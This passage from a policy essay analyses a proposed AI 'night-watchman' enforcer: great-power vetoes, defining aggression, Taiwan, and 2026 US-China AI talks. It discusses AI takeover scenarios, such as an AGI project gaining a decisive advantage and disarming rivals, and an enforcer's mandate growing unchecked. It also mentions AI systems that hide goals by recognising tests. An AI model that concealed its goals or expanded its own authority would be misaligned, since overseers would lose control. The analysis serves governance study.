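which means that q must be below 3%.

This limit is hard to meet. In the earlier example of testing an AI for hidden goals, about 1 in 900 systems that passed good tests was faulty, or 0.1%, so the state would join. When faulty systems recognised the tests, 1 in 11 systems that passed was faulty. The expected loss would be about 18, three times what the state could accept.

The limit also depends heavily on the kind of state and on the terms it gets.

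| Case | War losses avoided | Value of freedom to use force | Loss if the enforcer goes wrong | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 3 | 200 | 3% |
| State with plans to use force | 9 | 8 | 200 | 0.5% |
| State that expects a captured enforcer to rule forever | 9 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.3% |
| State that keeps its veto, so war risk falls only to 8% | 2 | 0 | 200 | 1% |
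| Small state whose war risk falls from 30% to 1% | 29 | 1 | 200 | 14% |

The small state would accept almost five times as much risk as the great power in the original example, because it has more to fear from its neighbours and less use for force of its own. A state that valued its freedom to use force at more than 9 would refuse even a perfect enforcer, so better alignment would not change its answer. This is a numerical version of Aron's explanation of the veto.

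Keeping the veto lowers the acceptable risk from 3% to 1%. The state gives up nothing, but it gets much less protection from war, and a captured enforcer would be just as dangerous. A veto would make joining more attractive only if it also made capture less likely or less harmful, for instance because the founders built a weaker machine.

Each government would use its own estimate of the risk of capture. The United States and China would each worry most about capture by the other, so both might put the risk well above its true level. The authority would need to satisfy whichever indispensable power was most suspicious. Other countries could offer that power trade or technology in return for joining. An offer worth 4 units would raise the highest acceptable risk in the original example from 3% to 5%, which would not be enough for a government that put the risk at 10%.

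### A veto over changes

*A night-watchman ASI* gives no country a veto over the watchman's daily work, but it suggests that only a consensus of the major powers could change or retire the watchman, which would give each of those powers a veto over those decisions.

Similarly, amending the UN Charter requires the approval of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Since 1945, members have enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen, but they have never limited the veto.

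A permanent member's veto stops the UN from acting, but a major power that blocked a change to the watchman's mandate would leave the watchman acting as before. If the watchman started to treat missile defences as preparation for an attack and dismantled them everywhere, a country with many missiles and few defences would benefit from the mistake and could block its correction. The original terms, including any exception for Taiwan, therefore matter a great deal.

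A consensus rule also has to identify the major powers. The UN Charter names its permanent members, and it still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics. The government in Beijing took over the Chinese seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet one twenty years later. The essay tries to avoid an outdated list by not naming countries, but a general formula also has problems. If a country needed more than a tenth of world output to have a say, only the United States and China would qualify today. A country near the threshold would have a strong interest in how its economy was measured.

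The draft AI treaty from MIRI would require the United States and China to agree on budgets and policies as well as on challenge inspections. Either country could therefore weaken the treaty by refusing to approve its budget, without openly opposing an inspection. Even a treaty written to prevent human extinction would thus give each country a veto over its daily operation, which is probably necessary to get both to sign.

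### An authority that nobody founded

A world authority might not need the consent of the great powers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note marked as work in progress, describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, although nobody set it up as one.

The process begins with a project that can align its AGI, so that the project's board decides what the system will do. The AGI helps build better AI, which in turn builds still better AI, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. If this goes far enough, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests that the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. The project would decide whether to share its power,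 for example by publishing its models.

Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long rapid improvement lasts and how much the project needs outsiders. If progress slowed early or competitors soon caught up, existing governments would remain in charge. Forethought doesn't claim to know which is more likely, but says nobody can rule out an explosion that is very fast, long and concentrated.

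Who runs the project also matters. A company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government starts out much stronger and can watch it or take control of it. A government project has no such authority above it, although foreign countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips unless they got access to the model. A group of governments would be the hardest to stop, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and might include the whole chip supply chain.

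Forethought nevertheless prefers a group of governments, because they could restrain each other if one of them became authoritarian. It makes several other recommendations, all weakly held and all limited to what the prospect of a world government makes more desirable:

- Governments should lead the project, since nobody designed companies to exercise political power.
- The members should be democracies. Forethought thinks the United States would not give up enough power for a global democracy, and that pushing for one might lead it to build AGI alone.
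- The first arrangement should be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years, when people could use AI to help design a better one.
- Each country should have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries do not get far more influence per person than large ones. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.
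- Countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty.

The temporary arrangement has a precedent in Intelsat, an international communications satellite organisation that began in 1964 under interim rules. The United States held a majority of the votes at first, then accepted a smaller share under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. But Intelsat's members could have built other satellites. A coalition that had already disarmed everyone else could much more easily put off the renegotiation, and excluded countries could do nothing about it.

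Restricting membership to democracies also means that China would not consent. China would see the coalition much as the Soviet Union saw the UN's Atomic Energy Commission when the commission voted ten to none. Forethought accepts this because it is reluctant to give authoritarian countries formal power over the project. The choice is defensible, since an authoritarian member could help turn the project against its own citizens or everyone else's, but it gives up the night watchman's main advantage, that no major power would want to prevent it.

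### How excluded countries might respond

Forethought warns that outsiders who expected a project to end up governing them might steal the model's weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project with military force. Sharing the benefits with them would reduce the temptation, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adds that it would be fairer. Assurances about sovereignty would be harder to believe from a coalition that was about to become far stronger than everyone else.

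Some strategists think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which adapts the logic of nuclear deterrence. Each power would know that its rivals could sabotage its most important AI facilities if it tried to build a superintelligence and dominate them, so none would try. For this to work, governments would have to notice a rival's attempt in time and agree on what counted as one. If they mistook an ordinary research project for such an attempt, they might start a war.

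Serious people can come to favour an attack, as some did during the American atomic monopoly. Several American generals argued for preventive war against the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that American bombers would destroy Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Bertrand Russell, who wanted a world government to prevent war, also called for the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war.

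Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The American public was tired of war, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. American officials also overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last, so they felt little urgency.

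Some of these restraints might be missing in a race to superintelligence. The largest AI data centres are easy to find from orbit, and a government that expected a rival to gain permanent control within months would not feel it had time to wait. Additional nuclear weapons also become less useful once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops giving an advantage. But the leading AI powers now have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1947. An attack on an American or Chinese project could bring devastating retaliation, unless the project had already learned how to prevent it.

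The danger of being bypassed could also make a great power more willing to join a shared enforcer. Suppose the state in the original example sees a 10% chance that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that it would lose 200 if this happened, and that joining removes the danger. Joining then saves it 29 instead of 9, and the highest risk it would accept rises from 3% to 13%. The rival becomes less willing to join, because a country that expects to win the race gives up more by sharing. An agreement is therefore most likely while both sides think they might lose.

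### Talks in late 2026

Governments are discussing much smaller steps than an AI enforcer. In July 2026 all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent only working-level officials and stressed economic growth and AI adoption. The UN's scientific panel made no policy recommendations, to keep its evidence out of politics. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when its present mandate ends.

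The two leading AI powers are also building separate groups. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, had 24 signatories by then. Neither group has powers comparable to those of the agency proposed in 1946.

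When the UN General Assembly opened in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls on AI. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

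Trump was nevertheless willing to deal with China directly. Later that week he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers that term for all AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

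The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The new channel could prevent a misunderstanding, but each government would still decide for itself what to do. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

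Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told the summit that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that the United States would not allow regulation that stifled it, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

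The result most relevant to an AI enforcer came out the following day. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human taking part (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

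That principle would allow machines to carry out a blockade ordered by a council of diplomats, but not to act against an invasion without a vote. At least by Bessent's account, the United States and China have therefore agreed to rule out for their own forces the autonomy that would let an AI enforcer escape the veto. They could still make an exception for a joint system, but nothing they have announced suggests they will.

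They are also still competing for the means to build such a system. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

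## Who decides what counts as aggression

If the great powers agreed to build an AI enforcer, they would have to tell it which acts to stop and what it could do inside a country to stop them. Before joining, a government would want to know how much sovereignty it would give up, including whether the enforcer could enter its laboratories, disarm its police or protect its rebels, and who would decide when the rules were unclear.

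### What happens inside a country

Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter forbids the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. Under Article 39, the Security Council determines whether a threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression exists, so in practice it decides how far the protection of domestic affairs reaches.

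The UN Security Council has sometimes read its powers broadly. In 1992 it found that the suffering in Somalia's civil war threatened international peace, although no foreign army had attacked anyone, and it authorised an American-led force. Two years later it authorised force to return Haiti's elected president to office after a military coup. Governments could accept this partly because the Council voted each time, and its permanent members could veto any such finding about themselves. An enforcer that acted without a vote would both make the finding and carry out the punishment.

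### Half a century of drafting

A League of Nations committee tried to define aggression in the early 1920s but gave up and instead offered the League's Council a list of factors to consider. At San Francisco in 1945, several delegations wanted a definition in the UN Charter, but most members of the responsible committee thought modern warfare made it too difficult to cover every case.

Wilmshurst's *Definition of Aggression* recounts the UN's attempts to define the term. In 1950 the Soviet Union proposed a list of hostile acts, under which the first state to commit one would be the attacker. The UN's legal experts could not agree on a definition, and one of them concluded that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". The General Assembly then appointed four successive special committees. The third met in 1959 and postponed the question to 1962, then 1965, then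 1967, and the fourth completed a definition in 1974.

The Cold War explains part of the delay, but any drafter would face some of the difficulties. Landlocked countries wanted "blockade" to include cutting off their route to the sea. Other governments worried that a ban on attacking fleets would apply to a coastguard protecting its country's fish. The delegates dealt with both problems in notes to a report, but the notes did not satisfy everyone.

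The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) lists acts such as invasion, bombardment and blockade, and treats the first use of force as evidence of aggression. But the Security Council may excuse a listed act because of "other relevant circumstances", and it may add acts that are not on the list. The definition therefore provides examples but leaves the decision with the Council, where it was before. According to Wilmshurst, the Council has almost never used the definition. An AI enforcer could learn the examples quickly, but it would still need somebody's judgement about when to set them aside.

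The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals, adopted nearly the same list in 2010 but limited the crime to people who control or direct a state's political or military action, and to acts that are a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter by their character, gravity and scale. A member state can opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over aggression. Unless the Security Council refers a case, the Court also cannot try nationals of non-member states for aggression, which protects the leaders of the United States, Russia and China.

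The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025) reports that by July 2025, 49 of the Court's 125 members had ratified these rules and the Court had opened no investigations into aggression. Members disagree about whether both the attacker and the victim must have ratified them, according to GIPA, a campaign group. Five countries proposed removing the special limits. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap* reports that France, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand led the opposition. The members postponed the proposal to 2029. None of these opponents is an obvious enemy of international law, so the reluctance extends well beyond governments planning a war.

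Russia's invasion of Ukraine fell into this gap. In May 2026, 36 states and the European Union created a separate tribunal for it (Anderson, 2026, *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"*). The tribunal can't try Vladimir Putin for now because he has immunity as president, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (2026), but investigators can still build a case. Few people outside Russia doubt that this was an invasion. Cases are harder for an enforcer when the facts are clear but governments still disagree about what to call them.

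### Taiwan

Suppose the founders avoid this drafting and give the enforcer a short rule: stop invasions and mass killing, and leave everything else alone.

China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces. Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency, but only about a dozen countries recognise it. To know whether a Chinese landing is an invasion, the enforcer has to decide whether Taiwan counts as a state. The UN's 1974 definition of aggression uses the word "State" without prejudice to recognition or UN membership, which leaves the question open. China would object if the enforcer treated Taiwan as a state, and Taiwan and probably the United States would object if it didn't.

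A Chinese landing on Taiwan would be unmistakable, but other actions would be harder to classify. One reader of the night-watchman essay asked what would happen if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. Chinese coastguard ships might also stop and search freighters on their way to the island, which looks like a blockade if Taiwan is a state and like a customs inspection if it is a province.

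*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that the founders might have to make an exception for Taiwan to get China to join, and calls this sad but perhaps necessary. Taiwan's roughly 23 million people would suffer most from it. The exception would also have to cover countries that wanted to help them, because an enforcer that kept American ships away would be protecting a conquest. But if the enforcer let every country fight, the United States and China could go to war over Taiwan, and preventing a war between those two is the main reason to build the enforcer. The fighting might also destroy the factories that make the enforcer's most advanced chips.

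An exception would weaken the rule elsewhere too. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling explains why "no nuclears" is an easier limit to keep than "some nuclears". Once a few nuclear weapons are acceptable, nobody can say why the limit should be ten and not eleven. "No invasions" is simple in the same way. After one exception, Russia could ask for another in Ukraine, and India and Pakistan could each ask for one in Kashmir.

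### A government that massacres its own people

The short rule covers massacres, but the enforcer would have to decide how many deaths make a mass killing, whether deliberate starvation counts, how early to step in, and what to do with the government afterwards.

The Khmer Rouge took power in Cambodia in 1975, and between 1.5 and 2 million people died under its rule. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and drove it from power. The UN General Assembly called on foreign troops to leave, and the Khmer Rouge's representatives kept Cambodia's UN seat for years. An enforcer with the short rule would have had to block the Vietnamese army and stop the killing on its own. Only disarming the guards would have left the people who ordered the killing in office, where they could still let their enemies starve, while removing those people would have meant choosing who governed Cambodia.

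The Security Council faced a similar choice over Libya in 2011. It authorised force to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's army, and the NATO air campaign that followed helped rebels overthrow him. Russia and China, which had abstained from the vote, complained that NATO had gone far beyond the mandate. Both would probably raise the same objection to an enforcer, as would any government that expected to use its army at home. Under its preamble, even the treaty that set up the ICC to punish genocide does not authorise any state to intervene in another's internal affairs.

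### A war of secession

In May 1967 Biafra declared independence from Nigeria, which blockaded it and sent in troops. Estimates of the death toll range from half a million to three million, and most of the victims died of hunger. Five countries recognised Biafra. If they were right to, Nigeria was invading a neighbour and not putting down a rebellion. Starving so many people might count as mass killing even if Biafra was still part of Nigeria.

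Both sides in a separatist war can cite existing law. Under the ICC's treaty, the rules on war crimes in civil wars do not affect a government's responsibility to defend its country's unity "by all legitimate means". The 1974 definition of aggression protects the struggle of peoples under "alien domination". The enforcer would have to judge which side had the better claim to the territory, and it could not avoid the question by treating both sides alike. If it stayed out, the side with more weapons would usually win. If it stopped all fighting at once, the rebels would keep whatever they held that day, and separatists elsewhere would learn to seize land quickly and wait for protection. China, India and Russia would object to this policy because they all have separatist movements to worry about.

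Neighbouring states often arm one side in a conflict. Wilmshurst explains that the negotiators of the 1974 definition of aggression could agree on how to treat such support only by limiting the text to "sending" armed groups. Earlier drafts had also covered organising and supporting them. An enforcer that followed this compromise might have to stop a neighbour from sending soldiers across the border but allow it to send rifles.

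### A laboratory that may be building a weapon

A suspicious laboratory has not invaded or killed anyone, so under the short rule the enforcer would have to wait until it was too late. The founders would want to let the enforcer act earlier, and then somebody would have to decide how much risk justifies force.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a laboratory with 50 workers is making a virus that would kill 10 million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so an enforcer that aimed only to minimise expected deaths would bomb the building, even if that killed everyone inside. In 9,999 out of 10,000 such cases, it would kill innocent people. Most governments would want a much higher standard of proof, but they could not work out how high from this calculation alone.

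Purpose matters as well as risk. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons allows its members to keep dangerous germs for protective work, such as testing vaccines. The US Army does such research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the US government would hardly let a machine decide whether its motives were defensive. It is similarly hard to tell harmless AI research from dangerous research, as Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Yet MIRI's draft treaty would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed.

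*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent for such operations. The precedent is awkward because bombardment of another state's territory is the second item on the 1974 list, and Iran called the strike aggression. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The same kind of attack can be a crime or an act of enforcement, depending on who has the authority to order it.

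### Panels, simulations and bargains

The night-watchman essay suggests several ways to settle doubtful cases. The most familiar is a panel of people, perhaps with AI advisers, who would interpret the rules as a court does. The essay leaves open who would appoint them, and most of the political fight would shift to that choice. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that judges at the International Court of Justice voted for their own countries about 90% of the time. Governments can also disable a panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

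Alternatively, the enforcer could simulate an agreed panel and do what its members would have decided. This would be fast enough for a crisis, and nobody could bribe or threaten the panel. The founders could test the simulation by convening the real people for a hundred practice cases and comparing the results. But the method involves many choices that are easy to overlook. Somebody has to pick the people, decide what evidence the simulation shows them, and say what happens if they fail to agree. In a real crisis the actual panel would never meet, so a state that lost could always claim that the real members would have taken its side. The panel's views would also become outdated, as have those of most educated Europeans of 1900, who would have classed a colonial uprising as a domestic matter.

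The essay's other suggestion is a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength. This presupposes that stronger countries should get more, and it leaves out countries that are not world powers. If the enforcer divided disputed fishing grounds this way and measured strength by military spending, a country that spent 50 times as much as its neighbour would get about 98% of the fish. A court might instead rule for the weaker country, as an international tribunal did in 2016 when it upheld most of the Philippines' claims against China in the South China Sea. China rejected the ruling.

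Once countries had disarmed, the enforcer could no longer base the bargain on their current military strength. It would have to use some other measure or keep rewarding strength from decades earlier. If it used wealth, rich countries would gain a permanent advantage even in disputes that had nothing to do with money. Still, of the three methods, this one most openly reflects what the great powers would demand, and it might be the one they accepted.

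### How a narrow task grows

The short rule also leaves out most of what the enforcer would need to do its job. It would have to watch laboratories to prevent an attack with an engineered virus. To remain stronger than everyone else, it would have to control rival AI systems by monitoring chips and data centres. A ban on dangerous research would require what Scher and colleagues call "multifaceted verification", so the enforcer would soon be monitoring scientists' work too.

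The night-watchman essay goes further and lists "AI-enforced authoritarianism" among the kinds of lock-in to fear, under a heading about preventing them. An enforcer that took this as an instruction would have to judge how governments treat their own citizens, and China might well regard that as a threat to the Communist Party. The essay also gives an example of extortion, in which the United States threatens to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Most people would dislike this tactic, but a peacekeeping machine would have to restrict drawings to stop it. One reader worried about AI-driven propaganda between the great powers and conceded that it would be even harder to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence.

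The essay describes an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave other powers its parts of Canada in return for the whole Milky Way beyond Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by it, because the signatories did not speak for later generations or know what they were trading. So if Singapore bought a similar claim and launched probes to settle it, the watchman should stop them. A reader replied that the world would simply ignore such a claim, as most of it ignored the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the lands beyond Europe. But a claim can be safely ignored only while nobody can occupy the territory, and self-copying probes could occupy it long before anyone else arrived.

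Another reader preferred a much smaller task, limited to rival AI systems and weapons that can copy themselves, such as viruses. This would avoid the questions about Taiwan and Biafra, but it would let ordinary wars continue and still need most of the surveillance.

Mandates can also grow without anyone rewriting them. States have amended the UN Charter only three times, mainly to enlarge two of its councils, but UN law "has developed mainly through practice", according to *Legal nature of the Security Council*. The Charter doesn't mention peacekeeping missions, for example. It also requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Security Council has long treated an abstention as meeting that requirement.

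If an AI enforcer read its charter literally, the founders would lose the flexibility that has kept the UN working. It could instead follow how the charter had been applied in the past, but it would have made most of those decisions itself, so each unusual decision that nobody reversed would become a precedent for the next.

### Bargaining when nobody can fight

The United Nations Charter has banned the threat or use of force since 1945, but governments still plan for war because they do not expect the ban to hold. An enforcer that made it hold would change even negotiations that never come close to war, because what a country will accept depends on what it could get if talks failed.

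Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, which the weaker one holds. The stronger would have a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is therefore worth 60 to the stronger country and 20 to the weaker one, and both would do better with any deal that gives the stronger between 60 and 80. If the enforcer bans war, the weaker country keeps the whole territory when talks fail, so it has no reason to offer any of it. The stronger country loses the 60 or more it could have expected without the ban.

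That outcome is fair when the weaker country is the rightful owner, but the ban helps whoever holds the disputed thing, rightly or not. Egypt gets more than 90% of its fresh water from the Nile, and in 2025 Ethiopia opened a huge dam upstream. Egyptian leaders have hinted for years that they might use force. If the enforcer prevented that, Ethiopia could hold back more water in a drought, and Egypt would need another kind of pressure, such as trade sanctions or cyberattacks. The enforcer might then have to rule on whether withholding water was extortion, a much broader role than stopping invasions.

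The reader who raised this objection thought that present property rights without war might be a reasonable default on Earth. But any country with a claim to land would then have a reason to seize it before the enforcer began work, and an occupier would have a reason to hold on until then. The founders could choose an earlier date for the borders, but they would then have to undo every later conquest, including their own. The default also wouldn't settle who gets unclaimed resources in space, because no one has rights to them yet.

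### What an impartial machine could change

Governments have often resisted outside enforcement because they expected it to be biased. Gromyko thought the UN's force would serve the West, and campaigners at the ICC's 2025 session complained of double standards in how international law treats aggression. An AI enforcer that treated similar cases the same way would resolve this complaint, provided governments could verify its goals, which they cannot yet do.

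An AI system would also be harder to intimidate. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court reports that in 2025 the United States sanctioned the ICC's prosecutor and four of its judges, and threatened further action unless the Court dropped its cases against Americans and Israelis. An AI system has no bank account or visa, so such sanctions would not affect it directly, but governments could still impose them on the engineers who maintain it.

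Another advantage is that governments could question the enforcer before they joined. China could describe ten thousand incidents in the Taiwan Strait and see how the enforcer would respond to each. No court offers anything like this. But clear answers could also prevent an agreement. Governments accepted the 1974 definition by consensus partly because they could attach their own interpretations to it. For decades the United States has kept the peace over Taiwan partly by not saying whether it would fight. An enforcer would need a position on Taiwan before it started work, and at least one founding government would dislike that position.

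Impartiality helps least when a government objects to having a judge at all. China says its claim to Taiwan is an internal matter outside foreign courts' authority, not that those courts would misjudge it. From Beijing's point of view, a fair and unbeatable enforcer that ruled for Taiwan would be worse than a biased court whose ruling it could ignore.

Smaller countries may see sovereignty differently. Iraq overran Kuwait in two days in August 1990, and Kuwait recovered its territory only because stronger countries chose to fight for it. Under an enforcer that stopped every invader, Kuwait would have to accept an outside judge and inspectors, but its defense would no longer depend on other countries' interest in its oil.
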